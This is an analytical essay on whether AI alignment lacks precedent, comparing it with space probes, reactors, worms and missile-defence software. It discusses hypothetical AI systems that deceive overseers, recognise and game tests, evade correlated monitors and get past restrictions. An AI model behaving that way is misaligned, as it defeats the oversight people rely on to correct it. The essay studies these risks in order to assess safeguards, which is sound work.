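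Because no one could reach the lander, engineers maintained it with software updates, and one of those updates had now left it unable to receive more. This could happen because one of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to the main antenna. The engineers had prepared for losing the second receiver. In January 1982 they had sent a program that would switch on the transmitter if the lander received nothing for about two months. But the transmitter also used the main antenna, so the program could help only if the antenna still pointed at Earth.

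By the time of the recovery effort, the mission had lost experienced staff and the computers that once sent its commands automatically, so people at the ground stations loaded commands by hand. Three early attempts could not have worked because the sequences lacked a necessary string of 256 bits. In February 1983 the team used new software to send 312 commands in a single session. JPL stopped trying in March but promised in *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) to listen once more in May.

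Forty years later, a very similar mistake did no lasting harm. JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) reports that on 21 July 2023 a series of commands accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth, so the probe could no longer send or receive. Voyager 2 reorients itself several times a year without any command, and the next reset was due on 15 October. Contact resumed before then, on 4 August, after a powerful transmission from Canberra reached the misaligned antenna. The reset was still a sound safeguard, because the mistaken commands had not disabled it.

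Mars Observer disappeared on 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Controllers had switched off its transmitter for a planned 14 minutes, to protect the tubes from shock while small explosive charges opened valves in the fuel system, and they never heard from it again. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) therefore had to explain the loss without wreckage or data from the failure. The board considered about 60 possible failures and ruled out those that did not fit the timing. It judged the most probable cause to be oxidizer that had seeped past one-way valves during the eleven-month flight. When the spacecraft pressurized its tanks, the oxidizer would have met the fuel in a narrow titanium tube and reacted violently. The engine was not due to fire for almost three more days, so accounts that say it exploded on restart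 are wrong.

The board said the evidence supported this explanation but did not prove it. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* summarises a separate review, which listed a fuel-system breach alongside a short circuit, a computer failure and the loss of both transmitters.

If the valves were to blame, caution contributed to the loss. According to the American Institute of Physics, the original plan was to pressurize the tanks five days after launch. Managers postponed this until the spacecraft neared Mars, because early pressurization had caused problems on other missions. Valves meant to hold for five days near Earth then had to hold for eleven months in the cold. Switching off the transmitter was also a precaution, and it deprived the investigators of their evidence. More broadly, the board criticized the project for relying too much on "heritage", meaning designs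 with a good record on earlier satellites. Those satellites had orbited Earth, and after engineers had adapted the designs for Mars, that record was no longer much evidence that they would work.

Space engineers test on the ground, build in spares and plan for remote repair, but they still lose many probes. In a tally from the early 2000s, The Space Review counted 20 failures in 34 American and Soviet or Russian missions to Mars, or 59%, which would be a terrible failure rate for something people could attempt only once. Rocket failures caused many of the early losses, and Astronomy's *NASA's failures* notes that NASA has done better since.

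A failed probe ends only one mission, however, and NASA later flew copies of Mars Observer's instruments on other orbiters. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies likewise says that if a power station explodes, people elsewhere can learn from it. Space probes are a precedent for a machine that nobody can reach, but not for a failure that nobody survives to study. Whether AI development allows a second attempt is a separate dispute.

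### Seconds to spare

A nuclear reactor has to run at k = 1, where each generation of neutrons is the same size as the last. In a typical water-cooled reactor, a neutron lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second before it causes another fission or disappears. If k rose to 1.001, there would be 10,000 generations in the next second, and the power would multiply by

1.001¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000

Neither an operator nor a control rod can respond to that. Reactors are controllable because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 arrive late, released by fragments of the split nuclei some 13 seconds afterwards on average. Averaged over all the neutrons, this delay stretches a generation from 0.0001 seconds to about 0.08 (0.0065 × 13). At k = 1.001 there are then only about 12 generations a second, so the power rises by roughly one percent a second and doubles in about a minute.

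The delay protects the reactor only within a narrow band. Once k passes about 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the growth, and the reaction grows much faster. Engineers therefore keep k well below that point. Most water-cooled reactors also have a physical safeguard. Their water slows neutrons down, which makes fission more likely, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away.

The reactor at Chernobyl lacked that brake. Graphite slowed its neutrons, and the water mainly absorbed them, so steam bubbles strengthened the reaction at low power. On 26 April 1986, operators were preparing to test whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it spun down. The power fell much further than planned, and xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. To keep the reactor going, the operators pulled out nearly all the control rods. When they pressed the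 emergency shutdown button, the rods started down from the top. Each had a graphite section below it that pushed water out of the bottom of the core, so for the first few seconds the shutdown system added to the reaction. The rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in, and the reactor exploded before then.

The science of the time could account for all of this. According to INSAG-7, a 1992 report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, tests at another Soviet plant had revealed the problem with the rods in 1983, and the designers had not fixed it. After the accident, Soviet engineers changed the rods and the fuel and made the shutdown faster, and other reactors of the type ran for decades more. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts three major accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in more than 18,500 years of operation, summed across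 all power reactors.

Nuclear reactors show that people can control a fast, self-amplifying process with a small margin for error. Reactor operators could do this because they knew the size of the margin and had instruments to measure how close they were to it. AI developers have neither for self-improvement. Reactor engineers also benefited from a natural delay, because some neutrons are released late. AI may have a similar delay in the months it takes to build data centres and train a large model, but nobody has shown that this delay would last if AI systems took over the research.

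### Things that copy themselves

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have no boundary like the edge of a reactor core, where a nuclear reaction stops. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one of the first in 1988. He meant it to spread quietly, so it checked whether each computer was already running a copy. In case administrators faked the result, he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until machines slowed to a halt. The worm affected thousands of computers.

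The Slammer worm of January 2003 was much faster. David Moore and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier. Because every copy of the worm was identical, network operators were able to contain it with one filter that blocked the kind of message it used to spread.

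Faults shared by copies of an AI should help defenders in the same way. Unlike Slammer, though, a capable model might try another route when the first one closed. But a worm of a few hundred bytes could run on almost any vulnerable server, while the largest AI models need expensive chips that few people own.

Living things adapt, and nobody can patch them. In 1935 Australian officials imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles and now number, by common estimates, more than 200 million. Trapping removes some locally. Nearly all the effective precautions with organisms come before release, such as quarantine and tests of which species a predator will eat. Even these can fail. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a virus on rabbits on an island chosen for its isolation, and the virus reached the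 mainland before they had finished.

A more dependable method is to release only things that cannot multiply. The United States got rid of the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living cattle, by releasing huge numbers of sterile males that mated without producing young. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to keep a model from accessing its own weights or the computers needed to run them. The model then can't copy itself unless it gets around those restrictions.

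### How close a precedent has to be

A precedent's overall likeness to AI is a poor guide to whether its remedy will carry over. Volkswagen's emissions software was far simpler than a chatbot, yet it defeated laboratory tests in the same way that alignment researchers worry AI models will. Employees have much more in common with a chatbot, but the two-person rule that works on them may fail on copies of one model. A precedent is close enough for a particular remedy if the condition that made the remedy work still holds.

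By that standard, every feature has a precedent, but this settles less than it seems to. The table lists the conditions each feature's remedy needs when that feature occurs alone. It does not show whether one feature can remove a condition that another's remedy needs, which is the core of the argument that the features compound.

| Feature | Closest precedent | Remedy | Condition the remedy relies on |
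|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Drugs with an unknown mechanism | Staged trials, then monitoring of patients | The drug acts the same way inside and outside the trial, and early harm stays small |
| Strategic behaviour by outsiders | Attacks on software | Patches and layered defence | Defenders survive the first attack and control the machine they repair |
| Strategic behaviour by the system itself | Dishonest employees; Volkswagen's test-detecting software | Limited access, shared control, audits, unfamiliar tests | Checkers are independent and can follow the work, and the system does not recognise the test |
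| Objectives that leave things out | Incomplete contracts and the principal-agent problem | Incentives, shared norms, enforcement | The agent knows the norms and has reasons to follow them, and someone can trace the damage |
| Irretrievability | Space probes | Ground tests, spares, remote repair | Tests match the conditions of flight, and the fault spares the means of repair |
| Rapid change and narrow margins | Nuclear reactors | Control rods, self-limiting designs, wide safety margins | Engineers can measure the margin and have time to act |
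| Cheap copying | Computer worms and released organisms | Filters, quarantine, sterility | Copies stay recognisable, or cannot multiply without outside help |

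## How features could compound, and the argument that they do

Some difficulties just add up. A piano is heavy and scratches easily, so movers bring an extra person for the weight and blankets for the scratches, and the blankets work as well on a heavy object as on a light one. Other difficulties are worse together than the sum of the two, because one prevents the usual remedy for the other. Movers usually handle a heavy piano by putting more people around it, but a narrow staircase has no room for them.

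Features of AI compound if one feature removes a condition that another feature's remedy relies on. The number of difficulties on a list doesn't show how many of them interact in this way, and even a short list may consist entirely of such pairs.

### Two safeguards

Suppose a developer tests an AI system before release and monitors it afterwards, and each safeguard misses 10% of dangerous faults. Out of 1,000 faults, 100 get past the test. If the monitor's misses are independent of the test's, the monitor catches 90 of those 100, and 10 faults, or 1%, get through both. Now suppose the 100 faults get past the test because the system has learned what its overseers look for and avoids showing it. If that also works on the monitor, the monitor catches none of the 100, and 10% of the faults get through both.

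Most real cases would fall in between. Let r be the correlation between the two safeguards' misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. By chance alone, both safeguards miss 1% of faults. At most they can both miss 10%, which is 9 percentage points more, and r is the fraction of those 9 points that actually occurs. So the share of faults that gets through both is

0.01 + 0.09r

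With r at 0.2, 2.8% get through, nearly three times as many as with independent safeguards. With r at 0.5, 5.5% do.

Two safeguards can miss the same faults without any strategy behind it, for instance if both are AI models with the same blind spots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If two AI monitors' misses were that closely correlated, 7.9% of faults would get past both, though forecasting errors are not the same as missed faults. The problem may grow, since both *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that better models make more similar mistakes.

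Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same comparison with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Even a partial overlap limits what extra layers can do. Suppose 5% of dangerous faults belong to systems that can fool any safeguard, and the other misses are independent. Two safeguards then let 5.3% through, and ten let through almost exactly 5%, which is the lowest rate that adding layers can reach.

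Overlap between safeguards matters more if people can't recover from a miss. Suppose developers build 20 systems with a dangerous fault. They should expect 0.2 misses if the safeguards are independent and 2 if they overlap fully. If a miss means a product recall, that is the difference between a good record and a mediocre one. If a single miss is irretrievable, the safeguards must stop all 20 systems. The chance of that is 82% (0.99²⁰) if they are independent and 12% (0.9²⁰) if they overlap fully. Strategic behaviour and irretrievability each do some harm here, and together they turn a fairly good chance of survival into a poor one.

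The calculation may understate the risk because it keeps each safeguard's miss rate at 10%. Developers would probably have measured that rate on faults that no system was trying to hide. A strategic system might raise the miss rate as well as the overlap between the safeguards' misses.

### Four versions of the argument

The most orderly account of the difficulties is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that make plans, understand their own situation and might seek power that nobody meant them to have. He names three difficulties that most other technologies lack:

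- **Barriers to understanding.** Engineers make bridges and rockets reliable partly by knowing the physics and designing each part accordingly. AI developers search for a network that performs well, then experiment to find out what they have got.
- **Adversarial dynamics.** Planes can be dangerous, but they never try to look safer than they are.
- **Stakes of error.** When a bridge collapses, the harm stays where it is. An escaped virus spreads and gets harder to contain. Carlsmith says that a store for a virus that could kill nearly everyone should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, which nobody asks of a bridge.

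Carlsmith mostly treats these as separate challenges, but two of them clearly interact. Opacity forces developers to rely on experiments, and an adversarial system can spoil the experiments. He mentions a case in which simulated organisms with no intelligence spoiled one. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to keep the organisms from multiplying too fast, so he tested each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs to disguise it, they evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck and multiplied quickly afterwards.

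Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote about testing in Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). He wishes AI safety were like car safety. Companies crash test cars and drive them on quiet roads, and if they still miss something, the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents and a recall. He gives four reasons why a good test result for an AI might mean less:

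- The system may have learned to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his doping.
- It may behave well only while people are in charge, like King Lear's daughters before he gave up his throne.
- Today's systems may be too simple to show the behaviour that matters, as mice are a limited guide to human medicine.
- Systems far beyond human ability may be as hard to prepare for as a first contact with extraterrestrials.

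Karnofsky comes closest to describing compounding in an aside about Volkswagen's emissions cheating. He guesses that regulators caught the company through road tests and by understanding the device that did the cheating. Both methods may fail with an AI system that is waiting for a chance to take power. Nobody can safely test it by giving it a real chance, because the failure could be irretrievable, and its network may be too opaque for anyone to find the equivalent of the device.

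He also borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child, and some want the money. The child can interview them and give them trial work but cannot see a CV or call a reference. The dishonest applicants understand the interview better than the child does, and if the child chooses badly, they could lose the whole company and any chance to choose again.

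John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, says in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that most technical fields make progress by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He thinks humanity probably survives if this works for alignment, so he looks for ways it could fail. A sudden jump in capability or a deceptive system could make it fail, but he considers some less dramatic possibilities more robust. If a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, the developers may stop reporting errors, so that the program fails silently and nobody knows what to fix. Wentworth says that training an AI on people's ratings of its answers has the same effect, because it rewards whatever faults the raters overlook. People may also not know what to look for, as with leaded petrol, where no laboratory test would have shown the effects of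 decades of exposure on people.

Wentworth argues that any one of these breakdowns is enough, so his case does not obviously depend on a combination. But he considers the objection that real organisations hide problems from themselves all the time, and humanity is still here. He answers that it is hard to wipe out the human species with twentieth-century capabilities. On his account, then, hidden problems are ordinary, and they become fatal only when a system is powerful enough that its failure cannot be undone.

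Yudkowsky and Soares go furthest in arguing that developers cannot work around the lack of a safe test. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say developers would most like to give a system a real opportunity to take over and see whether it does. Since a failed test could kill everyone, developers might instead trick a weaker system into believing it had the opportunity. But falling for the trick would show that the system was less capable than the one they are worried about. Developers could also study a system's internals and predict what it would do, but the prediction would rest on a theory of AI minds that nobody had tested on a system that could really take over.

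They illustrate the weakness of such a theory with physics. Suppose aliens had promised humanity great wealth for making an interstellar delivery and threatened to destroy it for failing. Scientists using Newton's mechanics would have had an enormous record of correct predictions, but the theory would still have failed at speeds close to that of light. Their only warnings would have been a few oddities, such as a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

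### The argument in premises

None of these authors sets the argument out as a list of premises. The following version is a reconstruction:

1. Advanced AI systems will be opaque and strategic, and their worst failures will be irretrievable, all at the same time.
2. The remedy that other fields use for each of these features relies on the absence of another. Drug trials assume that the drug does not know it is in a trial. Patching assumes that people survive the failure and still control the machine. Missions with only one attempt assume that engineers understand the physics.
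3. None of the remedies that remain is sufficient, alone or in combination.

Therefore, alignment needs new methods.

The features in the first premise come from Carlsmith, though Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident that AI will have them all. The second premise generalises from Karnofsky's remarks about Volkswagen and from Yudkowsky and Soares's discussion of testing, but none of them claims that it holds in every field. Only Yudkowsky and Soares clearly hold the third premise; Carlsmith and Karnofsky think that existing ideas might work.

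The argument is that each feature removes a safeguard developers would need to cope with the others. Developers who can't read a system have to rely on testing it. If the system is strategic, they can't trust the tests, so they have to rely on fixing problems as they appear. If the first serious failure is irretrievable, they can't do that either, and they have to get the design right in advance, which requires the understanding they lacked at the start.

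If any one of the three features is missing, people have a way to manage the risk. Psychiatrists can prescribe lithium without understanding it because lithium isn't strategic. Companies can employ people whose minds they can't read because they usually survive being cheated. And if developers could read a strategic system's plans, they could decline to release it, however much harm it would have done. The argument depends on the three features being present together. Generality, easy copying and rapid change make the risk harder to manage, because a failure can spread to more places and people have less time to test or repair. But they don't by themselves rule out any of these ways of managing it.

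### Whether the features arrive together

AI systems are already opaque, but strategic behaviour and irretrievability both depend on how capable a system is, and they may not appear at the same time. If AI systems start to deceive their overseers while they are still too weak to do lasting damage, developers will have time to study deception and learn from mistakes. Karnofsky expected this, so he called the problem of studying mice temporary. He worried that companies would be moving too fast by then to use that time well.

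Yudkowsky doubts that such a period would be enough. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he supposes that we know nothing about the order in which the alignment problems of a superintelligence appear as systems improve, and so expects about half of the others to appear after deception. That estimate is weak evidence because it rests only on ignorance, and the later problems could be easier. He has a better argument about one problem. A system can evaluate a real opportunity to defeat its creators only when it has one, so nobody can observe what it does with such an opportunity while it is still harmless.

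In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak says that Yudkowsky and Soares implicitly assume a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that is not. If the transition is gradual, systems might have a series of small opportunities, each a slightly better guide to the next. The pace of AI progress largely determines how sharp the transition is.

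### Long lists and repeated entries

Anyone can show that a technology is unprecedented by listing enough of its features. A dishwasher, for example, puts hot water, mains electricity, caustic powder and knives in one box, in a room with small children. Perhaps no earlier machine combined these hazards, but making dishwashers safe did not require a new science.

Suppose there have been 200 relevant technologies, and each feature on a list belongs to a random half of them. If the list has three features, about 25 of the 200 will have all three. If it has ten, a given technology has all of them with a probability of 1 in 1,024, and the chance that none of the 200 does is

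(1,023/1,024)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

So a new technology with ten quite ordinary features would lack a precedent about four times in five.

Features have to interact to compound, and their interaction has to defeat a remedy. Water and electricity interact in a dishwasher, where water makes a shock more likely, but dishwashers are safe because properly designed insulation works in the wet. A simple check is to imagine one feature gone and see whether some remedy would work again.

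Some of the ten contrasts that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between AI and nuclear weapons, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, pass this check, and others don't. Three are about people: venture-backed companies are not multiplying nuclear stockpiles by ten every year, everyone agrees that nuclear weapons kill, and the major powers take nuclear war seriously. Removing the disagreement among AI experts, for example, would not make any test more reliable, though all three contrasts are good reasons to worry about whether society will be careful with AI. The contrasts that belong to the circle are that weapons don't make plans, that most nuclear wars would leave survivors, and that engineers understand how a bomb works.

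Kraus objects that the list is "simply another analogy" and that someone could write a list pointing the other way. For instance, nuclear weapons were developed from explosives that were already lethal, whereas the predecessors of superintelligence have so far mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants. This objection shows that counting differences proves little. But it doesn't reopen any of the exits, because harmless predecessors are reassuring only if superintelligence behaves as they do.

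Some entries may also be one feature described twice. Yudkowsky and Soares list as separate contrasts that nuclear weapons don't replicate themselves and that they are hard to replicate. Carlsmith's barriers to understanding overlap less obviously with his adversarial dynamics. He says that people who understood a network's mechanics might still be unable to predict an agent much more sophisticated than themselves. That sophistication would also let a system deceive its overseers, so part of the difficulty appears under both headings. Karnofsky describes his four problems as fairly distinct, but he notes that a robust solution to the Armstrong problem might also solve the King Lear problem. If an AI never deceived anyone, people could ask it whether a given system would seize power.

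Counting the same difficulty more than once can make a problem look much harder than it is. Suppose alignment consists of four difficulties and researchers have a 50% chance of solving each in time. If the difficulties are independent, the chance of solving all four is 1 in 16, or about 6%. If they are the same difficulty described in four ways, the chance is 50%.

However, if deception, test recognition and evasion of monitors all come from a system's ability to outthink its overseers, they will tend to occur together, and the safeguards against them will tend to fail together. This is the case in which r is close to 1. The more the features share a cause, the more researchers could gain from a single solution, but the less they should rely on several partial ones in the meantime.

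### Whether each remedy fails

The second premise is too strong if it means that a remedy stops working whenever another feature is present to any degree. Computer security has coped for decades with intelligent attackers and with software that no single person fully understands. A field can also still learn something from iteration when feedback is slow and partly misleading. Max Harms considers a middle case in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagines a moderately powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and asks whether careful steps could lead to one that accepts it everywhere. Even so, he thinks that trying to build a superintelligence that accepts correction would be reckless and would probably fail.

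People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). He says we generally manage this by practising in situations that are less dangerous but similar enough to teach us what we need. We can also learn from AI failures that don't kill everyone, for instance by catching a system trying to take over. He recognises that the core worry is that AI may offer no practice that is similar enough.

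Yudkowsky answers in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that a remedy can fail even when its condition is met. Mars Observer was a comparatively simple machine and its engineers knew the relevant physics, but they still lost it. He describes difficulties such as novelty and inaccessibility as curses that engineers can fight but never lift, just as wings do not repeal gravity. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that a software update channel makes a space probe repairable. But it doesn't show that engineers' efforts are hopeless, since airliners almost always stay up despite gravity.

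His more direct argument makes the same point as the mock-dictator example, but with money. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would be honest with a billion. The two features do interact here, because a project with only one attempt needs practice, and strategic behaviour makes that practice unreliable. The strength of the interaction depends on how much behaviour with ten dollars, or a thousand, tells us about behaviour with a billion. For people it tells us a little, and banks do promote cashiers, though they also audit their directors.

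### Features that make alignment easier

AI also has features that help with alignment. Developers can copy and rerun a model, which no employer can do with an employee, and they can inspect and edit every number in it. Kraus notes that evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares often compare to training, had no engineer who could stop partway, check how things were going and introduce clever test cases. A fair count of AI's unusual features has to include these, and some of them work directly against the circle.

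Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (Cold Takes, 2022) sets out three hopes, one of which is that researchers learn to read a network well enough to tell whether the system is being deceptive or has goals nobody intended, and perhaps eventually to rewrite those goals. He put the chance of learning to do the basic reading at about 50% if really powerful AI arrived in less than a decade. Success would let researchers check for these problems directly, which opacity prevents.

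But Yudkowsky warns in *AGI Ruin* that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Karnofsky sees the same danger, though he suspects that an AI would find it considerably harder to disguise its internals than its behaviour. Developers could reduce the danger by using the detector only to check finished systems. Even then, if they kept discarding models that failed the check and trying again, they would eventually select one that passed for the wrong reason, as Ofria did.

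Karnofsky also hopes that developers can limit what AI systems can do or want. For example, they could train a system to write the code that a particular person would write, instead of whatever code best achieves a goal, which would leave it less room for unexpected strategies. Carlsmith suggests specialised systems. A system that is brilliant at one kind of medical research but can't hack, persuade or invest could be nearly as useful for curing cancer as a general system, and much less dangerous. Its failures would also be easier to survive. Both expect strong commercial pressure towards systems without these limits.

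The last hope is that AI can help with the work, by supervising other AI systems or doing alignment research. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) also emphasises automated alignment research as part of how the problem might be solved. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that help from AI is one of the things that could make alignment easier than engineering a nuclear power plant. But they think this help won't matter much, because nobody has a good way to evaluate proposed solutions or measure progress. People would therefore have to trust much of what the AI told them without being able to check it, so the AI would need to be very capable and already very well aligned.

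Wentworth has a story that supports their reply. A medieval lord watches a stranger mix the ingredients of gunpowder. One adviser says the powder will explode, and another says it will let the lord see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them, however long they argue. He could try the recipe, but he would be making explosives in his backyard on the instructions of someone he doesn't trust.

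The story also suggests a weakness in Yudkowsky and Soares's reply, because the lord could test the powder by lighting a pinch of it. Many claims about alignment can also be tested on a small scale. For example, a researcher can hide a fault in a small model and see whether an AI's proposed method finds it. No such test would prove that the method works on a superintelligence, but it can eliminate bad methods and identify safeguards that miss different faults from one another. Barak complains that Yudkowsky and Soares treat AI help as all or nothing, with systems either too weak to be much use or too dangerous to trust. Kraus similarly finds it hard to rule out AI systems that are capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone. The reply is convincing about the final step, where someone has to decide that a superintelligence is safe to run, but much less convincing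 about the work before it.

### Whether partial remedies combine

The premise that no remaining remedy is sufficient is the hardest to establish, because it covers every combination of remedies, including some that nobody has tried. Dung and Mai made a start by checking seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as early deception, sudden jumps in capability and collusion between AI systems. They considered only training and design, and left out monitoring and restrictions on deployed systems.

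The cheapest techniques, which are training on people's ratings, training on an AI's ratings and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, share almost all their weaknesses. A developer who uses all three therefore has little more protection than one who uses only the best of them.

Two other techniques complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty and adjusts them. Dung and Mai judge that early deception might defeat representation engineering, but that debate could expose it. They also judge that representation engineering withstands collusion and several other conditions that would defeat debate. The only condition that clearly defeats both is a system applying what it learned in alignment training to new situations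 in a dangerous way.

This is encouraging, but the comparison considers each condition separately. If a system is deceptive and its copies also collude, the debaters can agree to mislead the judge, which defeats debate, and the deception defeats representation engineering. Two techniques that cover each condition on its own can therefore both fail when the conditions occur together, and a capable strategic system seems quite likely to produce both conditions.

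The ratings are also rough, as Dung and Mai stress. For a technique in which a person repeatedly splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, they rule out deception and collusion as weaknesses in their table but say in their text that the systems may be prone to both. As far as they knew, nobody had yet built debate into a leading general-purpose model.

Remedies that don't depend on a system's good intentions may add more. Carlsmith's example is a contractor who has no access to the company bank account. This restriction works whether or not the contractor is honest, so it should be less likely to fail when tests fail. But it stops working if the contractor is a good enough hacker. The capability that lets a system fool its testers could eventually get it past its restrictions too, and r would rise again.

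Partial remedies may well be enough up to some unknown level of capability. They could still be very useful if they hold long enough for people to find something better, as Carlsmith hopes they will. But he calls trying to control powerful agents that don't fully share our aims "an extremely dangerous game". Karnofsky has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

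Even if all three premises are true and alignment therefore needs new methods, someone might still find those methods in time. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can on the present course, so they ask for a halt. In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky imagines asking an aerospace engineer to build a highly contagious virus that makes people immortal, using the methods that get probes to Mars. The engineer refuses because those methods start from a design that ought to work for well-understood reasons, and nobody has such a design for the virus.

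## Earlier technologies said to be new because of a combination

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that several difficulties, each manageable alone, put a technology beyond existing methods when they occur together. Experts had already said much the same about missile-defence software, complex industrial plants and recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms.

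### Missile-defence software

In March 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was meant to find and destroy thousands of warheads using computer-controlled weapons in space and on the ground. David Parnas, a software engineer with years of experience working on programs for military aircraft, joined a panel advising on the computers. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays explaining why he thought nobody could trust the software.

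Parnas (1985) begins *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. Bridge engineers can calculate what will happen between the cases they have tested, but programmers can't, because tiny changes in software can have drastic effects, as Dijkstra warned. Programmers depend on trial and error instead, testing a program in realistic conditions, releasing it and correcting the mistakes that users find. As examples, Parnas mentions programmers the Navy flew to its ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

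SDI ruled out this way of working. An enemy would choose the missiles and decoys and could change them on the day of battle. Nobody could test the system realistically without a nuclear war, and the war would be over in an hour or so, leaving no time to correct the program. SDI would also be the largest software project anyone had attempted.

Parnas found that the same features also ruled out the alternatives to trial and error. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle that the enemy would design. Parnas had also never seen a proof for a program of even 500 lines. Engineers have since proved much longer programs correct, but his point about specifications doesn't depend on program length. Engineers had built software that keeps working when parts of the system fail, but only where the likely failures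 were predictable and independent of each other, which they wouldn't be if an enemy attacked the system.

He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". His argument is about compounding, because each alternative needed something that another feature of SDI ruled out.

The rest of the panel disagreed. The Eastport Study Group, in *Summer Study 1985* (1985), accepted that the software would contain errors and that nobody could hold a full-scale test short of war. It even agreed that the contractors' designs it had seen were not feasible, but it blamed the contractors' approach. They had started with the sensors and weapons and left the software for later, which produced designs that depended on tight coordination among all the parts.

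The panel preferred small groups of satellites that would choose their own targets from what their own sensors detected. Two satellites would sometimes fire at the same missile, but preliminary simulations suggested that this would require only about 20% more shots than perfect coordination. Engineers could then test one group and infer how the whole system would perform. The panel pointed out that military planners already reason this way about offensive missiles. Nobody has ever launched a large salvo, but if a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 test flights, planners expect about 80% of the missiles in a large salvo to hit theirs.

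As with layered safeguards, this works only if the failures are independent. If all the missiles share a flaw that appears only in a real war, they may all fail, and the 20 test flights would not have revealed the flaw.

The Office of Technology Assessment explained in *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, that a copy of a faulty program fails under the same conditions as the original. The Eastport panel's answer was to have different companies write the software for different groups of satellites. That would reduce shared programming errors, but it would help less against a kind of decoy that no company had foreseen. Testing even one group realistically would also require a realistic enemy. The panel admitted that the groups should still coordinate while warheads were coasting through space, to keep too many of them from reaching the same area. Engineers would have to rely on simulations to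 test that coordination.

The two sides also had different goals. Parnas judged SDI by Reagan's aim of making nuclear missiles obsolete, which required extremely high confidence that the system would work the first time. The panel expected early versions only to stop enough warheads to make a Soviet planner doubt that an attack would succeed. If that defence failed, the United States could still deter an attack with its own missiles, as before. Both sides could therefore be right, Parnas about a near-perfect shield and the panel about a modest one. Cohen and Seitz, in *Star Wars Software*, complained on the panel's behalf that Parnas and another critic, Lin, were answering their own concerns and not the panel's report.

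The Office of Technology Assessment mostly agreed with Parnas. It saw a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically, losing at least 90% of its performance, in its first real war. The office noted that the long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. SDI officials replied that the armed forces had also deployed Minuteman missiles and the Aegis ship-defence system without complete tests.

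Nobody built the system. The Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1993 the Clinton administration dropped the plan to put interceptors in orbit. The United States later built a much smaller ground-based defence against a handful of missiles from a country such as North Korea. The cancellation doesn't show that Parnas was right, because politics and cost could also have ended a workable project.

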